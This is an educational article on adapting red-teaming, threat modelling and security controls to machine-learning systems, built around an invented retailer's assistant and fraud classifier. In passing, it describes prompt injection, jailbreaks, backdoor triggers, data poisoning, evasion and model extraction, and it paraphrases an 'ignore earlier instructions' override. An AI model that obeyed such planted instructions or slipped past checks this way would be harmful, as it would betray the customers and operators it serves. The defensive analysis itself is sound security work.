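# Red, blue and purple teaming for machine-learning systems: which security practices transfer and which do not

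## What do red, blue and purple teams do, and what does a learned model change?

A red team imitates a realistic attacker to test an organisation's computer systems and the people defending them. A blue team prevents, detects and responds to attacks. In purple teaming, the two teams work together, so that each attack they find leads to a defence that they then retest. Security staff developed these practices for software that people had written line by line. Many systems now also contain a machine-learning model, such as a classifier that scores card payments for fraud or a language model that answers customers. The model's behaviour comes from training on data. Some of the practices work on such a system unchanged, some need new settings, and others fail because they depend on somebody having written down what the system should do.

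The colours come from war games. Prussian war-gamers used blue blocks for their own army and red ones for the enemy, according to the encyclopaedia article *Military wargaming*. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) quotes a history by Micah Zenko that dates the term "red team" to the US military of the early 1960s, where red stood for the Soviet Union. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, computer security adopted the terms, and AI developers borrowed "red teaming" from there. People in both fields dispute whether AI red teaming is still a branch of the computer security practice.

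The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise, partly to show "what works for the defenders". The team chooses an adversary and copies its goals, techniques and favourite tools. At Google, where Fabian leads the red teams, that adversary may be a nation state, a criminal, an activist or a malicious insider. The blue team is mostly people whose everyday duties are watching alarms in a security operations centre, running the infrastructure and handling incidents. They rely on technical and organisational safeguards called controls.

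A penetration test is smaller than a red-team exercise. It is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a defined target and report the weaknesses found. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) distinguishes it from vulnerability scanning, in which a tool only checks for known weaknesses, whereas a penetration tester exploits them to see how far an attacker could get. A red-team exercise also tests whether anybody notices the attack. According to the US federal catalogue of security controls, in the copy at ATO Pathways, such exercises examine an organisation's "capability to implement effective cyber defenses". Suppose testers discover that they can read a shop's customer database through an outdated library on its web server. In a penetration test, they would report the weakness. In a red-team exercise, they might carry dummy records out over several nights to see whether and when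 the blue team caught them.

European financial regulation describes a full exercise in unusual detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) generally requires the most important banks, payment firms, trading venues and insurers to let testers attack their live systems. It calls this "threat-led penetration testing", but contrasts it with conventional penetration tests, which often cover a single system in isolation. An outside firm first spends about four weeks finding out who would plausibly attack the institution and how. Its findings are raw material for a threat model, a structured statement of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, with what means and by which routes. The testers then have at least twelve weeks to reach agreed objectives. Only a small control team and a few others know about the test. The blue team is not told, because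 staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a password or a network connection so that they can continue to the later stages. Rules of engagement, agreed before a test, set its scope, permitted methods, safeguards and reporting to keep it from doing real damage. For example, the European testers may not touch systems outside the scope or deliberately interrupt critical functions, and they have to remove their tools afterwards.

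After the attack, the testers and defenders read each other's reports and replay the attack step by step. They then begin purple teaming, in which they discuss other ways in or try out, on the live systems, scenarios the testers could not finish. As a last resort, the European Commission also permits a limited form of purple teaming during the attack, in which the testers carry on after the blue team has detected them.

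### A retailer's assistant and the pipeline behind it

The examples from here on use an invented but ordinary system, a retailer's customer-service assistant. The retailer took an open-weight language model (one whose parameters anyone may download) from a public hub and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on old customer tickets. The assistant can search a document store that includes returns policies and product pages, and it can issue refunds through a tool. A separate fraud classifier scores each refund, and a high score holds the payment until a staff member reviews it.

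Both models come out of an ML pipeline, the chain of steps from collecting data, through training and storing the model, to serving it and using it in an application. The language model's developer gathered huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, long before the retailer was involved. The retailer then added the tickets. For the classifier, the retailer collected its own records of past refunds, each labeled as honest or fraudulent.

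In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the data. Each version of the classifier is trained once, on labelled refunds. A language model usually goes through several rounds. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text, then trains on example answers written by people, and often also on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use these later rounds to curb harmful output. The retailer then fine-tunes the model on tickets. Before release, developers evaluate the result on examples they kept out of training.

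The trained model is then a file that can be shared. The language model's developer uploaded one to the hub, and the retailer downloaded it. Fabian and Crisp warn that many formats for storing models are in effect program code, so merely loading a tampered file can install malware on the machine. At the serving stage, the retailer runs the models on servers that accept requests.

The last stage is the application. For each customer message, ordinary code builds a single text from the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions to the model), passages from the document store and the message. The model outputs either an answer or a call to the refund tool. If it calls the tool, the code carries out the call and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. A language model that uses tools in such a loop is an agent.

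Different organisations often handle different stages of a generative AI pipeline, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on learned systems. The retailer cannot inspect what happened upstream of the hub. It is also exposed at its own end, because this year's tickets and refunds become next year's training data, and the customers who write the tickets can influence what the model learns. The taxonomy describes the same weakness in industrial plants, where operators retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant. An intruder who feeds in false sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector to overlook the real attack later.

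### What attackers do to a learned model

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by pipeline stage, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. For predictive models such as the fraud classifier, the main classes are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Generative models also face versions of poisoning and privacy attacks, as well as misuse and attacks through the prompt.

Evasion means altering an input, called an adversarial example, so that a model gives a wrong output. The attacker does not need access to the training data and does not change the model. Researchers usually compute adversarial examples with an optimisation method that searches for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, such as faint noise that makes a classifier label a dog as a cat when a person still sees a dog. Real attackers can use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers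 found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Against the retailer, a fraudster might split one large refund claim into several small ones until the scores are low.

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some attacks aim to ruin the model for everyone. In an early demonstration against spam filters, researchers put long runs of words from legitimate e-mail into spam messages used for training, and the filter began to block legitimate e-mail. Other attacks change the model's output on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In Fabian and Crisp's example, a student with access to the training data for an essay-grading model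 inserts the word "Serendipity" into all the essays with top marks, and the model learns to give good grades to essays containing that word. An attacker can also change the model's parameters directly, which the taxonomy calls model poisoning. One way to do this is to upload an altered model to a public hub. This is probably the most worrying way for the retailer, since it would install the altered model in its own systems.

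Privacy attacks extract information from a model, and some recover its training data. Fabian and Crisp report that researchers got a language model to reproduce several people's full names, addresses and telephone numbers, although that information had appeared only once in the training data. The retailer's old tickets are full of such details. Membership inference is a weaker attack that establishes only whether a particular record was in the training set, but even that can be damaging if the data came from a clinic, for example. Model extraction copies a model's abilities by querying it and training another model on the answers. The copy's internals will differ from the original's, but it can perform similarly. The retailer's base model is free to download, so nobody needs to extract it, but a fraudster with a copy of the fraud classifier could practise attacks on it in private. According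 to Vassilev and colleagues, extraction is often a step towards other attacks.

Misuse is an attack goal specific to generative models. The attacker wants the model to do something its owner has tried to prevent, usually to produce harmful material, and the people harmed may have nothing to do with the system.

In attacks made of plain text, the attacker may be the user or a third party. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, as when a visitor to the shop's website coaxes the assistant into explaining how to make a poison. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user, as when a customer words a message to override the retailer's system prompt and get a refund without returning the goods. It is indirect when a third party plants the text in a document, web page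 or e-mail that the model reads, and the user is then often the victim. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide a sentence in a product page that makes the assistant send a customer who asks about a kettle to a false login page.

A blue team can close the account of a customer who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but after an indirect injection, the account in the log belongs to an innocent user. The wording of the attack may not show which kind it was, because planted text can use the same tricks as a jailbreak.

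### Four assumptions of the usual playbook

Much of the retailer's system is ordinary software, including the website, the database under the document store and the code of the refund tool. Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on real AI systems to be ordinary cyber threats, and the usual security practices are right for those. But these practices rest on four assumptions that fail wholly or in part for the two models: that there is a specification to test against, that the same input gives the same output, that instructions and data can be kept apart, and that a fault can be found and fixed at a particular place in the code.

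The refund tool has a specification that no refund may exceed the price paid, so a tester who gets €60 back on a €40 order has clearly found a fault. No one wrote a comparable rule for the fraud classifier. Its developers trained it on labelled examples, it fits most of them, and everyone accepts some errors, so one fraudulent refund with a low score proves little. Researchers therefore use a standard from outside the model, typically that two inputs which mean the same to a person should get the same treatment. Vassilev and colleagues describe chatbots that withheld harmful information when a forbidden word was written in plain English but supplied it when the same word was drawn in keyboard characters. One of the two responses must be wrong under any specification. Most customer questions to the assistant have no such test, so the red team has to agree with the retailer beforehand on what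 counts as a failure.

Developers rely on repeatability when a tester reports a fault, because they need to follow the tester's steps and see the same fault. A language model, however, assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the serving software commonly picks among them at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much the choice varies. The same message may be properly refused nine times and get a refund the tenth. Adding a page to the document store can also change the text that reaches the model, which makes results even harder to repeat. Because an attacker can try again, a single refusal tells a tester little, and the natural measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is met. The fraud classifier is more repeatable, since the same refund will normally get the same score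 until the retailer retrains it. But a nearly identical refund may get a very different score, and evasion attacks exploit this.

Programmers have spent decades learning to keep instructions and data apart. When a shopper types a name into a form, a well-built program passes it to the database as a value to store, never as a command to execute. If a program fails to do this, an attacker can type a database command into the form and have it run, which is known as SQL injection. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to a similar flaw, in which the retailer's instructions, the retrieved pages and the customer's message all reach the model through one channel. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, but they have no dependable remedy for the flaw in language models because of how these models process text. Exploiting this flaw takes very little skill.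 In an example from Fabian and Crisp, a student defeats an automatic grammar checker by adding to a faulty sentence a request to disregard the earlier instructions and answer "correct". The retailer's fraud classifier is not vulnerable to this attack as long as its inputs are figures, such as the amount and the age of the account, because figures cannot contain instructions.

Faults in a learned model are also harder to repair. In ordinary software, a developer finds the faulty line, corrects it and adds a test that will fail if the fault returns. A model's behaviour comes from a great many parameters acting together, so there is no single faulty one to correct. The retailer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or remove the assistant's access to the refund tool. Filters and narrower permissions leave the fault in the model. Adversarial training does change the model, by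 training it on attacks so that it learns to resist them, but Vassilev and colleagues find that this usually reduces accuracy on clean data. They describe the available defences in general as empirical, meaning that they are used because they seem to work, without proof that they will. A correction can also affect people it was not meant for. If the retailer retrains its classifier to catch fraudsters who split their claims, customers who honestly return an order in three parcels may find their refunds on hold.

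## How does threat modelling change when part of the system is learned?

Threat modelling usually starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system as external entities (people and outside systems), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees. On the retailer's diagram, customers, suppliers and the public model hub are external entities. The processes include the code that builds the text for the language model, the language model itself, the refund tool and the fraud classifier. The data stores hold documents, old tickets, refund records and model files. One trust boundary runs between the customer's browser and the retailer's servers, and another between the hub and the folder where the retailer keeps its models.

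At each element, the analyst asks a fixed set of questions. Microsoft introduced one of the most widely used sets, STRIDE, whose letters stand for six threats. Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, and tampering means altering data or code without permission. Repudiation means doing something and being able to deny it afterwards. Information disclosure means letting people read what they should not, and denial of service means making a system unusable. Elevation of privilege means gaining powers beyond one's permissions. Some questions apply only to some elements. For example, spoofing applies to customers and programs but not to a database, although a database can leak.

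STRIDE is simple, and *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto baseline. But it is not especially reliable even for ordinary software. The paper cites an evaluation in which analysts took a fairly long time to apply STRIDE and still overlooked threats.

The table below applies the six questions to the retailer. An analyst who knows web security but has never worked with machine learning should be able to fill in the rows marked "ordinary". The rows marked "model" require some knowledge of how the two models learn or what input they take.

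| Element | Question | Threat | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Spoofing | A fraudster logs in with a stolen password and asks for refunds | Ordinary |
| Supplier's product page | Spoofing | A sentence on the page poses as an instruction from the retailer | Model |
| Downloaded model file | Tampering | The file contains program code that runs when the retailer loads it | Ordinary |
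| Downloaded model file | Tampering | Somebody has changed the parameters to add a backdoor | Model |
| Refund records | Tampering | An intruder edits the database to mark fraudulent refunds as honest | Ordinary |
| Refund records | Tampering | Staff wrongly approve fraudulent claims, and the classifier later learns from them | Model |
| Refund log | Repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the log cannot settle it | Ordinary |
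| Refund log | Repudiation | The log shows the refund but not the text the model had read, so nobody can tell who prompted it | Model |
| Old tickets | Information disclosure | An intruder copies the database | Ordinary |
| Old tickets | Information disclosure | The assistant repeats one customer's address to another | Model |
| Fraud classifier | Information disclosure | A fraudster submits many claims, notes which ones the retailer holds, and trains a copy | Model |
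| Assistant | Denial of service | Bots flood the website with requests | Ordinary |
| Assistant | Denial of service | A few messages send the model into a long loop of tool calls | Model |
| Refund tool | Elevation of privilege | The tool's database account can also change prices, and an intruder uses it | Ordinary |
| Refund tool | Elevation of privilege | A customer talks the assistant into a refund that the rules forbid | Model |

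Many of the threats come in pairs. Asking the same question about the same element leads to one threat that security analysts have seen many times and another that few would think of. STRIDE's categories are broad enough to cover both, but the ordinary analyst lacks examples of the less familiar kind.

Evasion fits the six questions less well. A fraudster who splits one large refund claim into several small ones doesn't impersonate anyone, change any records or read anything secret, and every figure in the claims may be true. An analyst who knows about evasion can file it under tampering, but someone who doesn't would not discover it by working through the questions.

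### What the diagram leaves out

In ordinary software, a person who can edit the values in a database still cannot rewrite the program that uses them. But after the next round of training, the model's behaviour will depend on the retailer's tickets and refund records, so permission to add a record is a weak form of permission to change the program. It therefore makes sense to ask who can contribute to a training set and who reviews the contributions, as one would for source code.

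Asking who has access to a database, the usual security question, can give false reassurance when the database holds training data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data. But only 47.1% of that group used no public data, and 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it before the company collected it. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) also fine-tuned models from third parties. The retailer is exposed through both its public data and its third-party model.

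A second gap is that analysts draw trust boundaries between elements, but the language model's input needs boundaries inside it, because it mixes text from the retailer, a supplier and a customer. The diagram shows this input as a single arrow from the retailer's own code to a model on the retailer's own server, which seems to need no boundary. The model cannot reliably enforce a boundary within its input. One way to repair the diagram is to label each part of the text with its author and trust the model's output no more than the least trusted author. The diagram then shows that the call to the refund tool may carry a supplier's instructions into the payment system, and the analyst will ask what checks that call.

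Analysts using STRIDE also look for failures of a few classic security properties, chiefly confidentiality, integrity and availability. Some harms from a learned model are hard to describe in those terms. If a visitor coaxes the assistant into explaining how to make a poison, none of the retailer's secrets have leaked, its records are intact and its website is running. The victim may be someone who has never visited the shop. Calling this a failure of the assistant's integrity stretches "integrity" to mean little more than "good behaviour", which the analyst still has to define. An attacker also doesn't always need the system to make a mistake. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers made autonomous cars stop by showing them "phantom" human figures with no depth. The attack succeeded because the cars responded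 as intended, since their developers had given priority to human silhouettes.

The retailer can deal with this by adding a column to its threat model for people harmed, including those outside the system, and by listing unacceptable outcomes before looking for the attacks that would cause them. It will also need the list to agree with a red team on what counts as a failure.

### Extensions for learned systems

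Several researchers have adapted STRIDE by adding elements to the diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe a version by Mauri and Damiani that adds the assets of each stage of the ML pipeline, such as the collected data and the trained model. For each asset, the analyst first works out how it can fail and then which breach of a security property would cause the failure. For example, the labels on the retailer's refund records fail when they no longer match the truth, and one cause is staff approving a fraudster's claims. This method would produce the row about wrongly approved claims, which an analyst who asked only about intruders would miss.

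ADMIn, a framework by another group, organises the search by three entry points: datasets, models and inputs. For the retailer, these would be the tickets and refund records, the file from the hub, and the messages and pages that the assistant reads. A team can go through this short list in an afternoon, and it covers most of the "model" rows in the table. It works less well for an agent because it focuses on how an attack gets in, while the damage an attack can do depends mostly on which tools the agent can use. A list of entry points does not prompt a team to ask whether the assistant needs to issue refunds by itself.

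MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers can use against AI systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as access to a model, and a technique is a way of getting it. The layout follows ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary intrusions, which many blue teams already use. STRIDE helps an analyst think of separate threats, while ATLAS is more useful for joining them into a route. For instance, an attacker might copy the fraud classifier, practise against the copy, and then submit the claims that got through. Because MITRE keeps revising the catalogue, a threat model built on it should record the version. ATLAS also includes case studies of both real incidents and researchers' exercises, so an entry is good evidence that an attack is possible but weaker evidence that criminals use it.

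ThreatFinderAI automates part of this work. The analyst adds prompts and pre-trained models to an ordinary data-flow diagram, and the tool uses ATLAS and other collections to help build graphs of possible attacks.

In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO, a framework for modelling threats to agents. It divides a system into seven layers, including the underlying model, the data, the software that runs the agent, and the other agents and services the agent deals with. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for attacks that cross between layers. The supplier's hidden sentence crosses layers, since it enters with the data and does its harm through a tool. A retailer with one assistant and one tool can probably spot that attack without the seven layers, but they may be worth the effort for a company whose agents pass tasks to each other. *LLM in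 the Middle* (2025) keeps the STRIDE questions and applies them to several ways of deploying a language model, to show how design choices change the threats.

There is little evidence that any of these extensions helps analysts find more threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025 and, from 337 candidates, kept eight studies of methods for learned or generative systems. Six of the methods had been tried on a case study, one had only a proof of concept, and one had a usability study. They then applied three methods (ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI and a STRIDE-based framework for AI services) to a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and attachments and writes market reports. They checked the results against the ten main risks for language-model applications listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

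The three methods produced different threats, so someone who relied on one would have missed threats that another would have suggested. All three gave limited support for some categories, particularly risks from the software supply chain and from the people who use the system. But the comparison covered only one system and scored the methods against a published list, so a method scored well by covering known categories. It also had no group of analysts using plain STRIDE with the OWASP list, the simpler alternative that the new methods need to outperform. An earlier study that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite suggests that this alternative might do quite well, because it found that written descriptions of the system and of threats were sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete.

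### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The retailer's table has fifteen rows, too many for a small security team to address at once. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at technology companies, argue that threat models should rank attacks by cost. The analyst first makes a rough estimate of how likely an attack is by comparing its cost to the attacker with what it would bring in. The analyst then combines likelihood with potential damage to assess the risk, and the organisation decides whether that risk justifies the price of a defence.

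Two rows of the table show the difference this makes. A fraudster trying to copy the fraud classifier would have to buy and return goods repeatedly, wait days for each result, and infer the score from whether the payment was late, whereas a customer only has to type to talk the assistant into a forbidden refund. The refund attack should therefore rank above copying the classifier, even though model extraction has a large academic literature. Penetration testers can later take their targets from the ranked table.

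"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that researchers have mostly studied attacks that take a lot of effort, while real attackers seldom use gradients because guessing and experience are easier and work well enough. A gradient measures how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use it to guide the search for an adversarial example, and thousands of papers use such methods.

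The paper's first piece of evidence is a description of the spam defences at Facebook, where one of its authors worked. A post passes through four layers. The first checks for scripts and bots, which stops people from sending thousands of test queries. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third whether it behaves like a spammer's. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers like to attack examine the content only in the fourth layer. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. An attack that fools the classifier in a laboratory gets past only a small part of these defences. The retailer has a smaller set of layers, since a claimant needs an account, an order and a plausible history before the fraud score matters.

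For their second case, they took the 100 evasive phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues also discuss and sorted them by tactic. The tactics were like those phishers have used for decades. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left the name out.

According to the paper, attackers may have used gradients, since a blurred logo could in principle come from an optimiser. A more serious problem is that the sample contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain. An attacker with a very good optimisation method would produce pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, and those would never have reached the analysts' queue. The case shows that crude evasion is common and sometimes works, but it is much weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare.

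The third case was a public competition in 2021, in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them and the pages would still look the same. Four teams managed all seventy evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries to the detectors. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, and by that measure the first team did best. But its two members took 42 days, whereas the single contestant who used 608 queries finished in 12. The winners had considered building a copy of the detectors but decided it would use too many queries. The case is weaker support for the general claim than it may seem, because the rules rewarded contestants for making few queries and criminals have no such rule. It does show that the attacks mainly took skilled people's time, which a query count doesn't measure.

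Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. Images were used in 63%, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. We can therefore learn little about fraud scores from this literature.

### What practitioners report

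Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that some evasion and poisoning attacks do occur in practice. The respondents worried more about ordinary security, such as access control, botnets and theft of computing resources. Those who dismissed an attack on a model as irrelevant often did so because their application or the way they deployed it made the attack infeasible.

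The respondents' low concern could reflect either sensible threat modelling or unfamiliarity with the attacks, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Only 28.7% of the respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and those who knew more tended to worry more. Apruzzese and colleagues report a similar difficulty with a 2020 survey of 28 companies, in which most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks.

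The 2023 survey avoids part of this problem because it asked mainly about facts, such as who could query the model and how often, rather than about fears. The researchers compared the answers with what published attacks assume. All six kinds of attack they considered, including poisoning, evasion and model copying, were possible somewhere in the sample, but the papers' assumptions were still "too generous" to the attacker. Outsiders could both access the model itself and submit inputs, the most convenient conditions for evasion, in only 4.1% of cases. For evasion that doesn't require the model's internals, the figure was 34.6%.

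The most interesting mismatch was in the number of queries. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range most published evasion attacks needed. Poisoning research had a similar mismatch, because 13 of the 16 papers in an earlier review altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, more than most companies in the survey exposed. The retailer should therefore check its own limits before it borrows a threat model from a paper. If the website lets anyone send the assistant unlimited messages, attackers can send as many queries as the published attacks need, and a limit would be an inexpensive control.

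Respondents reported these figures about their own systems in spring and early summer 2023. Most of their companies were in Europe or North America, and the survey excluded people who only worked with a service such as ChatGPT. It therefore describes companies that built or trained models, and it hardly covers agents with tools.

Later work has added less than the number of citations suggests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds good reasons why an intruder would not, chiefly that intruders lack the detector's parameters and cannot easily query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises a more serious concern for defenders, that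 an attacker without gradients can change a file at random, keep whichever version the detector rates least likely to be malware, and repeat. This is slower than using a gradient, which shows where to look, but it is still a systematic search, and a defender who prepares only for lucky guesses would not be ready for it.

The claim about gradients is easy to accept for language models, but it isn't very reassuring. An attacker may find it easiest to get around a spam filter's model by using a stolen account, whereas the easiest attack on the retailer's assistant may well go through the model, using a sentence of ordinary English.

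### Attackers with AI agents

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest route that works, and that in 2022 the academic methods were rarely the cheapest. Capable AI agents give no reason to doubt the first claim, but they could undermine the second, because much of the cost was skilled labour. An AI manager at the security company Sophos, quoted in the paper, said the expense was in engineering a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not in calculating an adversarial example. Agents are now good at writing tools and trying one variant after another.

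The best recent evidence on how attackers use agents is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November 2026. The agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use agent frameworks originally written for red teams, together with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. These frameworks are faster and more exhaustive than people working without them, and they learn at once from failed attempts. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

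The rise is recent. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, on 3 November, experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the growing number of vulnerabilities AI was finding.

The NCSC's account supports the first part of the argument. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attackers used a powerful new tool to find forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces more quickly. For the retailer, this makes the "ordinary" rows of the table more urgent, and neglecting them to study adversarial examples would be a mistake.

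The account provides no evidence on the second part, since the reported attacks were on ordinary systems and nothing in it concerns evasion, poisoning or the copying of models. Such attacks may still not be worth the trouble, even when labour is cheap. Attackers may also still have forgotten keys to exploit, or companies may not notice attacks on their models. It would be rash to assume that methods confined to the laboratory in 2022 will stay there.

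Cheaper labour reduces some obstacles to an attack more than others. An agent can write and test thousands of messages to the assistant for very little money, so a rating of "unlikely" that relied on the attacker running out of patience is out of date. The agent must still buy something before it can claim a refund, and then wait for the fraud classifier's decision. Limits on orders, accounts and queries remain useful because they restrict how many attempts even a clever attacker can make. The retailer would do well to record the reason for every low rating in its threat model. A rating based on "needs two specialists for six weeks" needs review every few months, while one based on "needs a genuine purchase for every attempt" can stand until the refund process changes.

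## Which ordinary security controls carry over?

Seven of the fifteen threats in the retailer's threat model are ordinary, and its security staff already have controls against them, such as logins, backups and software updates. If those controls also protected the two models, the staff could leave most of them as they are. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) checked this for NIST in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, going through 106 security outcomes and noting for each whether AI calls for anything special.

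An outcome is a result an organisation wants from its controls, such as tested backups of its data. The 106 outcomes come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which groups them under six functions. The draft has three columns of notes on each outcome. The "Secure" column covers protecting AI systems, and the other two cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Where Megas and colleagues found nothing special, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient. The table below shows how often they wrote this in the Secure column.

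| Function | Main subjects | Outcomes | Standard practices apply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy, responsibilities, suppliers | 31 | 18 | 58% |
| Identify | Inventories, risk assessment, improvement | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Protect | Access, staff training, data, platforms | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| Detect | Monitoring, analysis of suspicious events | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Respond | Managing, investigating and containing incidents | 13 | 8 | 62% |
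| Recover | Restoring systems, keeping people informed | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Total | | 106 | 57 | 54% |

The count leaves out two borderline cases. For monitoring computers and software, the phrase covers only AI activity that a person started. For monitoring outside service providers, Megas and colleagues don't use the phrase, but they say the methods stay the same.

A little over half of the outcomes need nothing new. They include keeping an inventory of hardware, checking users' identities, controlling who can enter the server room, encrypting data on the network, and telling the public how recovery is going. The share is lowest for Protect, which contains many of the technical safeguards. It is highest for Recover, but three of its eight outcomes are about keeping records or informing people, and reclassifying one outcome would move the share by 12.5 percentage points.

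The phrase appears mostly for the less urgent outcomes. Megas and colleagues gave each outcome a proposed priority, and the phrase appears for 47 of the 50 with the lowest priority, "foundational", 8 of the 33 with moderate priority, and only 2 of the 23 with high priority. Those two are managing the risks from suppliers and protecting stored data. Both use the usual methods, but they matter more for an AI system because it depends so heavily on its data and on other companies. The pattern arises partly because the same people judged both whether an outcome needed anything special for AI and how urgent it was. They also warn that "foundational" does not mean unimportant. Still, a security manager who reads only the total could conclude that half the work is finished and overlook that most of the more urgent work remains.

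### How far to trust the count

These are expert judgements. Megas and colleagues call setting considerations and priorities "a subjective exercise", based on observations in the field and specialist knowledge. Nobody tested whether organisations that applied standard practices to those 57 outcomes were secure.

The draft is also inconsistent in ways that probably make the count too high. For 15 of the 57 outcomes, a separate column of general remarks still offers advice, most of it about AI. For learning from security tests and exercises, for example, the Secure column has only the standard phrase, yet the general remarks recommend AI red teaming and joint tests with the suppliers of models and data. The draft is also inconsistent about checking restored systems after an incident. It treats standard practices as enough for AI systems in general, but its column on AI used for defence recommends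 checking restored models for leftover poisoning and measuring their accuracy. The retailer's fraud classifier needs those checks as much as a malware detector does.

The count could also be too low in places. For supply-chain risk, Megas and colleagues say that the practices remain the same, but add that data deserves as much care as software. That could be classed as either a new practice or an old one applied to a new asset, so the count is only precise enough to support "about half."

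NIST warned that the December 2025 draft could change significantly. Participants at a January workshop called for consistent terms and more specific guidance based on risk, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In November 2026, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the December 2025 draft and gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence".

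### Adjusting single controls

A security team given an outcome such as "access permissions are managed" must still work out what to do. The US federal catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more specific, and NIST is writing overlays that adapt its controls to particular kinds of system. NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI in January. The project, then called COSAiS, became COSIS in October because of the same executive order, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST had planned a public draft by the end of June, but its October update offered only the January outline.

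In one of the outline's two business examples, a model predicts when machines will fail. In the other, a model screens job applications, and the employer updates it after seeing which candidates did well. The fraud classifier resembles the screening model, because strangers supply the inputs and later results go back into training. Separate overlays for generative models and agents are still to come, so the retailer has to work out for itself how the advice applies to its assistant.

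NIST worked out eleven controls as examples and left the wording of the requirement unchanged in all of them. For vulnerability scanning it specified when to scan, and everything else it added is guidance on how to apply the controls to a model. Five of the eleven already belong to the catalogue's standard set for moderate-impact systems, where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and the other six are additions to that set. In the overlay, NIST assumes that an organisation has the whole standard set in place. A small retailer may well not, and in that case the ordinary controls are the place to start.

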